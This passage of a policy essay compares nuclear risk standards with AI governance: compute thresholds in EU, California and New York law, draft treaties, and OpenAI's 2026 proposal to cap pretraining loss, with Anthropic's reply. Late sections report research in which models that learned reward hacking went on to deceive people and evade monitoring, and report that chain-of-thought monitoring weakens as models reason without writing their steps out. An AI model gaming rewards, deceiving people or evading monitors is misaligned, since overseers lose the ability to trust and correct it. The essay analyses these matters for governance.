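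British regulators combine this duty with two numbers. They normally consider a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public unacceptable, and they seldom ask for further reductions below about 1 in a million. The NRC's advisers proposed a similar arrangement in 1980, with an upper limit, a lower goal and a duty to reduce risk further where the cost was reasonable. The NRC dropped the duty from its accident goals in 1983. It also decided that a plant meeting all the numeric objectives needed no more cost-benefit analysis, which created a clear stopping point but removed the pressure to reduce risk further.

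The NRC kept a duty to hold radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that this duty rests on the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. Scientists find it hard to test the assumption at low doses because they can't separate a few extra cancers from the many that would have occurred anyway. If the assumption is right, every reduction below the dose limit lowers cancer risk.

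The United States is moving to abandon that duty. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to adopt "science-based radiation limits" as part of a plan to speed up reactor construction, and the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which precautions become stricter as workers' potential doses rise. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported in late August that the agency was still preparing to drop ALARA.

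The maximum doses would stay the same: 100 millirem a year for the public, or about ten chest X-rays, and 5,000 for workers. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the change only removes ambiguity, according to McDermott (2026) in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. Justin Friedman, a nuclear consultant, complains that ALARA made regulation a "moving target", since a company could never be sure it had done enough. The precautions can also cause harm. Kathryn Higley, who heads a national council on radiation protection, gives the example of a worker whose respirator and protective suit cause heat stress more dangerous than the radiation.

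Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that ALARA already allows such trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it. He also points to a proposal to raise a standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to clarify what "reasonable" means, not to scrap the principle.

The two sides disagree about whether doses will rise towards the limits. The NRC and the industry expect them to stay low because work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive. That is plausible for workers, whose exposure costs the company money. But the limit's history supports the critics. An international commission recommends that workers receive no more than 2,000 millirem a year on average. The NRC once declined to match this, partly because actual doses were already lower. It could tolerate a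 looser limit while ALARA held doses down, but it now proposes to keep that limit without ALARA. Higley suggests that the United States may need to adopt the international figure if the NRC drops ALARA.

### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are much less certain than the Reactor Safety Study's. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Researchers asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, gave a median of 5%. Those asked about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI gave a median of 10%. The second event is part of the first and can't be more likely, so the wording of the question apparently had a large effect on the answers.

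Debate did not bring the estimates together either. The Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI debate sceptics for several weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) gives both groups' final estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. The worried group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, about 170 times lower. The top of the Reactor Safety Study's range was only 25 times the bottom, and the Lewis committee thought that range far too narrow. Both AI exercises predate the models of 2026.

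More surveys would not close this gap, because reactor engineers start with parts whose functions and failure rates are known, and nobody has a comparable list of the failures that would have to combine before people lost control of an AI system. A capable system might also defeat several safeguards for the same reason, like the mechanic who disables both pumps. Analysts can still use event trees for narrower dangers, such as a criminal getting past a model's filters, where developers can test some of the steps.

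In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend using probabilities to inform decisions but not to make them. A risk threshold might state, for example, how much a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. They want companies to define such thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds, the abilities at which a model would be too dangerous without better safeguards. Companies would then decide mainly by testing for those abilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, which could play a more direct part in decisions if risk estimates improve.

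This is close to how the NRC used its goals, with a probability of death at the top and more practical targets underneath. The NRC could roughly calculate how a core-damage rate of 1 in 10,000 related to a neighbour's risk of 1 in 2 million. For AI, experts would have to judge that link, so a worried expert and a sceptic could start from the same tolerable risk and choose very different capability thresholds.

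## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Lawmakers have so far attached duties to AI models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, which engineers can count, and have avoided putting a number on the tolerable risk of AI catastrophe. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in the California and New York laws. Crossing these thresholds only triggers duties, whereas draft treaties would use the same measure to set a worldwide limit.

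### Counting a training run

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

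training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half of the American threshold. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula includes only those parameters.

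Outsiders who don't know these figures can estimate training compute from the hardware. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that speed for 90 days, it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. A developer would need about 32,000 such chips to reach 10^26 operations in that time, and about 3,200 to reach 10^25.

California's rules for reviewing its threshold help explain why compute appealed to legislators. The California Department of Technology must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on all three. A company has to budget for a large run months ahead, so it knows early whether the law will apply, whereas it can't test a model for dangerous abilities until the model exists. A building with 32,000 advanced chips is also hard to hide, which helps outsiders verify how much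 compute a developer uses.

### What the thresholds set off

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations to American policy. Developers had to tell the federal government if they planned to train a model above it, and share the results of their safety tests. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, which was a rare attempt to match a compute threshold to a particular danger.

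President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but legislators kept using its threshold. California's legislature had already put 10^26 into a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, saying that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures. Nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^26, and later drafters seem to have chosen it largely because it was already familiar, as Schelling's theory of focal points would predict.

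| Law | Threshold | What it sets off | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Reports to the government on training plans and safety tests | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Public reports and incident reports; more for large companies | State legislature |
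| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Similar to SB 53, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | State legislature |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the training-compute total. These are later stages in which developers refine a model and reward it for doing tasks well. Developers with a model above the threshold must publish a short report when they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but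 doesn't require it.

The EU threshold is easier to contest, and officials can correct its errors case by case. The law only presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is among the most capable, and its developer can argue that it is not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use it.

The Commission can change the threshold itself without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California gave up that flexibility. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency set compute thresholds by regulation. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust a definition, but an analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of that power among changes that answered opponents'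 concerns. The same changes removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. The Department of Technology will now recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and legislators must pass a law to adopt them.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on the most advanced models. It argues that regulation should start with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But a transparency law must still define whose models it covers, and that definition can go out of date as quickly as detailed rules.

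### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people usually overestimate how much compute the company uses. Most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, and some took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion of the news, notes McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. So Anthropic did not get below the 10^26 threshold by leaving out reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts.

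SB 53 defines a "frontier model" purely by compute, so some of the most capable models in the world are not frontier models under California law. This is a serious failure for a threshold meant to identify the frontier. McCandlish said, for example, that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, fell outside the rules because regulators relied on the 10^26 compute threshold alone.

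Anthropic had expected its models to exceed the threshold. In early 2025 the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that later models would be much bigger, according to a note reproduced by Willison (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that xAI's Grok-3 had become the first model above 10^26 that February. Extrapolating the trend, it projected around 30 such models within a few years. Forecasts like this suggested that the threshold would eventually cover too many models, and McCandlish's disclosure showed that it was also excluding some of the most capable ones.

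McCandlish did not say which models he meant, so some of this year's most capable models may still have exceeded 10^26. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did, but that several of the smaller Opus models did not. Nesov had previously estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and he revised several assumptions after the disclosure. If his new guess is right, his earlier estimate was at least three times too high for some of them. Outsiders can evidently misjudge compute by enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, even though developers may be able to measure it easily.

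Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, drew a broader conclusion the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to OpenAI's proposal to track pretraining loss, which some people want to use in place of compute. According to a report by 机器之心, he argues that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of what a model can do than loss, because better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains in capability. He adds that as AI makes researchers more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research.

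Kaplan added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI development. Companies need large amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A company could run thousands of experiments to find a better method and then train the final model in a fairly small run. A threshold that counts only the final run would miss most of that compute.

### Three years of efficiency gains

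In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(36/8), or about 23, over three years.

The table applies the estimate to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train when a law passes. The last column uses the same chips and 90-day run as before.

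| Halving time | Reduction over three years | Operations needed for an equivalent model | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 8 months | 23-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1,400 |
| 5 months | 147-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 | 220 |

On the central estimate, a developer could train an equivalent model after three years without reaching even the EU's threshold. The 2023 order is now a little over three years old, and its threshold would have had to fall below 5 × 10^24 operations to keep covering models as capable as those its drafters had in mind. The US-Soviet limits on missile launchers failed in a similar way when engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile.

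The estimate is uncertain, and it may understate recent progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers only the years from 2012 to 2023, as a researcher points out in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, so it leaves out later advances such as large-scale reinforcement learning. For 2026, Nesov guesses that new methods made pretraining about three times more efficient. That is close to the 2.8-fold gain that the eight-month rate implies for a year. A member of the evaluation group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026), thinks gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

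These figures describe average performance and are not a forecast of danger, because the compute needed to produce a particular dangerous skill may fall at a different rate. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed threshold meant to cover models of the same ability would be six times too high within three years.

### Should the number go up or down?

In a policy framework published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended a lower threshold, and it later revealed why its own models made one necessary. The framework would cover companies that develop models using more than 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic added that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, as dangerous models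 become cheaper to train.

McCandlish said that the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. Anthropic deserves some credit for candour in asking for stricter rules on its own products. But the claim is also good publicity, and a large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small rival.

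*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objected in October 2026 to a bill by Anthropic that treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. Sacks warned that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point about compute, because many more companies will be able to afford a training run of that size as chips become cheaper. But few startups would meet the revenue and spending tests that Anthropic proposed in June. The greater weakness of those tests is that they would exempt a small company that had trained a dangerous model cheaply.

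Sacks and Anthropic disagree partly because they expect the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models should rise as companies build larger ones, while one meant to identify models able to do a certain kind of harm should fall as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the largest runs triple in size every year and efficiency also triples. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^26 would be 2.7 × 10^27 if regulators raised it in line with the largest runs. If they lowered it to keep covering the same level of ability, it would be 3.7 × 10^24, about 730 times lower.

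SB 53 requires the California reviewers to recommend updates so that the definition of a frontier model continues to apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Yet the law defines catastrophic risk by the harm, for example more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, and a model doesn't become less able to cause that harm when a better one appears. The legislature's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

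California's government is considering rules that would depend less on compute. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies, an emergency power to shut models down, and authority to cap the use of AI to design its successors. A standard that applies to every company needs no threshold for coverage, but the state would still have to decide how much testing to require of a small developer.

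### A first filter

The debate over compute thresholds dates from 2024, when the two best-known papers on the subject appeared. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that the thresholds were short-sighted and likely to fail. She wrote that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that most thresholds did not account for improvements from better data, or from giving a model tools and more time to work on each question.

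Hooker also pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones. For example, Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, was overtaken within a year by Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in parameters, because Meta trained its model on over four times as much text. By the formula above, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training Llama took about 7 × 10^23. That is still a fivefold reduction in about seven months, faster than any rate in the table, though a single pair of models is weak evidence of a trend.

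Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more modest use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk and should not determine what safeguards a model needs. But regulators can't examine every model and need an easy way to decide which ones to look at. Heim and Koessler therefore recommended that regulators use compute as a first filter, followed by tests of what the model can do, and adjust the threshold as the technology changed.

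Hooker's prediction has held up better for the laws that legislators actually wrote. She expected the relationship between compute and capability to change too fast for a fixed threshold to keep up with, and just over two years later most of one leading developer's new models were below the American threshold. She suggested, among other remedies, thresholds that move automatically, such as one that covers a fixed share of the largest models. But such a threshold would also have missed an unusually efficient model, because it would still rank models by compute.

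Heim and Koessler's argument still holds in a narrower form. A first filter can catch many harmless models, because later tests will clear them, but it should not miss dangerous ones, because nobody tests the models it misses. A threshold of 10^26 now misses some of the most capable models, while 10^25 probably still catches most of them. The Commission can also lower the 10^25 threshold or designate models individually. Compute therefore remains usable as a first filter if the threshold is low and officials can change it quickly. Heim and Koessler said it should work this way, but under the American state laws it does not.

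### Have developers trained to just below a threshold?

There is no public evidence, including in Anthropic's disclosure, that a developer has kept a training run just below a legal threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. Developers who were avoiding the law would tend to stop slightly short of 10^26, but McCandlish said that some models used much less, and Anthropic wanted the threshold lowered to include more of its own models. Developers also save money by training efficiently, regardless of the law.

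The lack of evidence that models cluster just under the threshold is not very reassuring, because leading developers usually keep their compute figures secret and outsiders could hardly detect such a cluster. Companies also have little reason to avoid crossing the threshold under current laws, since the required reports cost far less than training a model and many developers already published such reports voluntarily.

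When the stakes are higher, companies may redesign their products to stay below a threshold, as Nvidia did with its chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Because the rule threatened its sales in a major market, Nvidia within weeks offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The American government tightened the rules a year later. A compute threshold that stopped companies from training a model at all would give them a similar incentive to stay below it.

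Developers could also keep a released model below the threshold by training it on a larger model's answers. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller model with 5 × 10^25. The smaller model may inherit much of the larger one's ability. SB 53's definition counts the original run and later modifications of the same model, but doesn't mention the compute behind another model's answers. The larger model would still be a frontier model under the law, but the released one might not be. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered some models trained this way.

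### From trigger to worldwide limit

Several draft treaties would limit training compute worldwide. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed one in 2023. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop its development, published a more detailed draft. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training Llama 3.1 took about 38 times the proposed maximum. Even Nardo's ceiling for 2026, described in the first section, is about six times that maximum.

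The draft also requires governments to monitor every cluster with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The H100 is roughly the chip in the calculations above, and 16 of them would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. This gives inspectors a wide margin of safety at today's efficiency, but new methods would shrink it. If the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months, then after three years a run at the 10^24 limit would be as effective as a run of 2.3 × 10^25 operations was at the start, close to the estimate that Nardo used for GPT-4.

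MIRI's draft would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, and let a technical body revise the thresholds. This addresses the main weakness of a compute cap, but governments would have to police ideas as well as data centres, which is a serious drawback. A researcher testing a new method on a large model still needs many chips, which inspectors can look for, but small experiments would be much harder to find.

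McCandlish's disclosure is a problem for treaties that leave research unrestricted. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers assumed, clusters outside the monitoring system may soon be large enough to do so. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A allows for, so a pause in development could not last as long.

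Nesov thinks the outcome depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations for the first Fable 5, as he guesses, and methods have since become three times more efficient, a rival would still need 10^26 to match it. On the earlier assumptions, that would take about 32,000 chips three months. A monitoring system could look for a project of that size now. With the requirement halving every eight months, the number of chips would fall to about 1,400 in three years, unless the treaty slowed research.

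Other proposals also measure compute, but across a company's whole operation. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want laws or voluntary commitments to restrict the total compute that companies use to make AI more capable. This limit would cover the experiments that lead to more efficient methods, which a threshold for each run leaves out. It would also require someone to decide what counts as capabilities work. They would rather include some harmless activity than let companies relabel research to escape the limit.

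*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. Companies would log how they use their chips, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen argue that basic checks would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that stronger ones could hold the error to about 6%. A limit on the share would also weaken as the company grew. Once its total compute had grown 3.3-fold, 20% of it would equal the original 66%, so a lasting limit would have to cap the amount of compute as well as the share.

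## The 2026 proposal to limit AI by pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Unlike a cap on compute, a limit on loss would restrict the result of training rather than the resources used, so a developer could not escape it by finding a more efficient way to pretrain. The proposal comes from one company and includes no figure, but no other current effort comes closer to setting a common number for AI. Anthropic published its own loss data and a detailed reply within two weeks.

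### Scoring a model's guesses

During pretraining, a language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss depends on the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of *n* tokens,

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and its score depends on the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next word.

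Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss.

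A model that predicts a text better can also be used to compress it into fewer bits. A token with probability *p* takes at least −log₂ *p* bits to store (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*), so the three tokens above need one, two and three bits.

### What Pachocki proposed

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training it to compress a very large body of data, and that developers' other methods mostly make use of the intelligence this produces. If so, a fall in loss is an early sign of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for. Loss also remains useful after models answer every question on a benchmark correctly, because it can keep falling when the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

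The loss values come from OpenAI's internal test set, and 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) gives the main ones. The table's middle column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
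| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.76 | 47% | A run of new results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When the pretraining loss reached about 0.76, the models began solving them one after another. Pachocki thinks research on deep learning, the technique behind these models, could see a similar rush of results around 2027, once models can do much of the work on pretraining methods themselves. OpenAI's agents are already progressing toward this. On tasks that would take a human researcher two to four hours, the share they completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

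Pachocki wants developers to have shared standards by the time they first use models in the 0.68–0.70 range. These would cover how to evaluate such models and how developers should attack one another's arguments that a model is safe. He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. They would then set another limit and milestone.

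His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts and look for signs of misbehaviour. The method works only if the model does its important thinking in writing. OpenAI researchers reported in November that models with lower loss can do more complex reasoning without writing it out, and the company has seen some decline in how well it can monitor GPT-6 Astra this way. This finding is the best reason to use loss in particular, because it suggests that loss tracks part of the danger as well as general ability.

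The proposal still lacks its most important figure, the value at which developers should stop. Pachocki gives only a range in which he expects surprises, and Altman and Brockman's essay of 30 November gives no number. When critics raised technical problems on the day Pachocki's essay came out, several OpenAI employees replied that the company was not yet making a specific proposal.

### A sudden fall in loss

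Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the figures for the evaluation group METR. OpenAI had published the loss of 13 models, all measured on the same text from its own codebase. A line with one bend fits the losses well. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

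The bend may be less worrying than it looks. Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman similarly described a model that OpenAI finished around March 2026. If so, the curve steepened because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten. gw considers this the leading explanation and criticizes METR for omitting it.

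The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape could be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. The test set also consists of code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did, which would lower their loss on the test set without making them better at predicting other text. Later tests on open-weight models, described below, suggest that the choice of text matters less than Ord feared.

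Capability indices show no matching bend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score, and METR has its own version, the MCI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note, published by METR on 5 December, which suggests a possible reason is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a raw model predicts each token immediately, whereas a finished model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a test question. A model with a mediocre loss may therefore score well because it reasons well at length, and a model with a better loss may gain less from the extra tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

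The indices may also be missing some progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Progress at Anthropic does seem to have sped up, though by much less than OpenAI's loss would suggest. METR estimates that the general capability of Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before.

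### Choosing the figure

Nobody knows how to tell from a model's loss what the model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI learned that 0.76 mattered for mathematics by reaching it. If developers had agreed in 2024 to stop just before models could produce original mathematics, they would not have known where on the scale to stop.

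Pachocki's next window comes from extrapolation and has the same weakness, but his design makes the weakness matter less. Because developers can lift the limit after reaching a milestone, it only has to come early enough, not exactly when the danger starts. If it comes too early, it delays development, which some advocates of slower development consider a benefit in itself.

A perplexity of exactly 2 corresponds to a loss of 0.693, in the middle of Pachocki's window. A model with that loss typically gives the correct token a 50% probability. Schelling expected bargainers to settle on round numbers like this one, and it would be easy to explain to a minister. But the number is round only because of the test set OpenAI happened to use, and the same model would score differently on novels or on another company's code.

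The harder problem is who would have to stop first. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model. If the minimum permitted loss were above the unreleased model's, OpenAI would have to shelve that model. If it were somewhat below, OpenAI could continue for a while, and every rival could catch up before the rule stopped anyone. Nardo's 2023 compute ceiling was also too strict for an existing model, since the leading developer had already exceeded it.

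### Stronger models with a worse loss

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, welcoming the data and offering to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He shares Pachocki's main worry, that AI might start to build better AI without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, summarized the reply as a finding that the limit would not work. Kaplan put it more mildly, saying that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks that a complete system for pacing AI would have to mitigate.

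He argues that pretraining loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows OpenAI's losses next to scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 while pretraining loss barely changed. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

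These examples show that loss alone is not enough to judge capability, but it is still relevant. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairest pair to compare, because neither had the heavy reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was ten points higher. Loss seems to be a reasonable guide to capability only when the later training is similar.

Anthropic's newest models fit that reading. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased ones, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

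### Making the number look worse

Under a limit on loss, a developer gains by making its models look bad at prediction. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that a company could change its training to raise the measured loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. This is the adversarial kind of Goodhart effect, and it is worse here than for most measures because a company cheating on an exam it wants to pass must still produce good answers somehow, while a company that wants a bad score only has to do badly at something its customers will never notice.

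Researchers outside the companies mostly agree, though they differ on how much it matters. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Alek Westover, who work on forecasts and policy at the AI Futures Project, expect that outsiders would notice crude cheating and could then tighten the rules. To catch subtler attempts, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out any ability the developer had hidden.

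Honest changes to training could cause as much trouble as cheating. Developers may have good reasons to train models on a task other than predicting the next token, or on data that happens to worsen the loss. An auditor would have to judge why the company made the change, and Larsen and colleagues admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming.

### More reinforcement learning

Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining loss would push work into reinforcement learning, much as the naval treaties pushed competition from battleships into cruisers. He thinks reinforcement learning is also more dangerous than pretraining. The model learns whatever earns the reward, so if a task has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it. Anthropic has thousands of these training environments, and Kaplan cites evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents.

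The fear is that a model will carry a habit learned in one training environment into other situations. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, describes research Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in situations outside their training. If a loss limit led every developer to add many more training environments in a hurry, some would contain flaws.

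According to oaoage, Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is no solid science yet of alignment, or making a model's behaviour match what people intend. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question, because a rule that treats reinforcement learning as the main danger would affect companies differently from one that limits pretraining.

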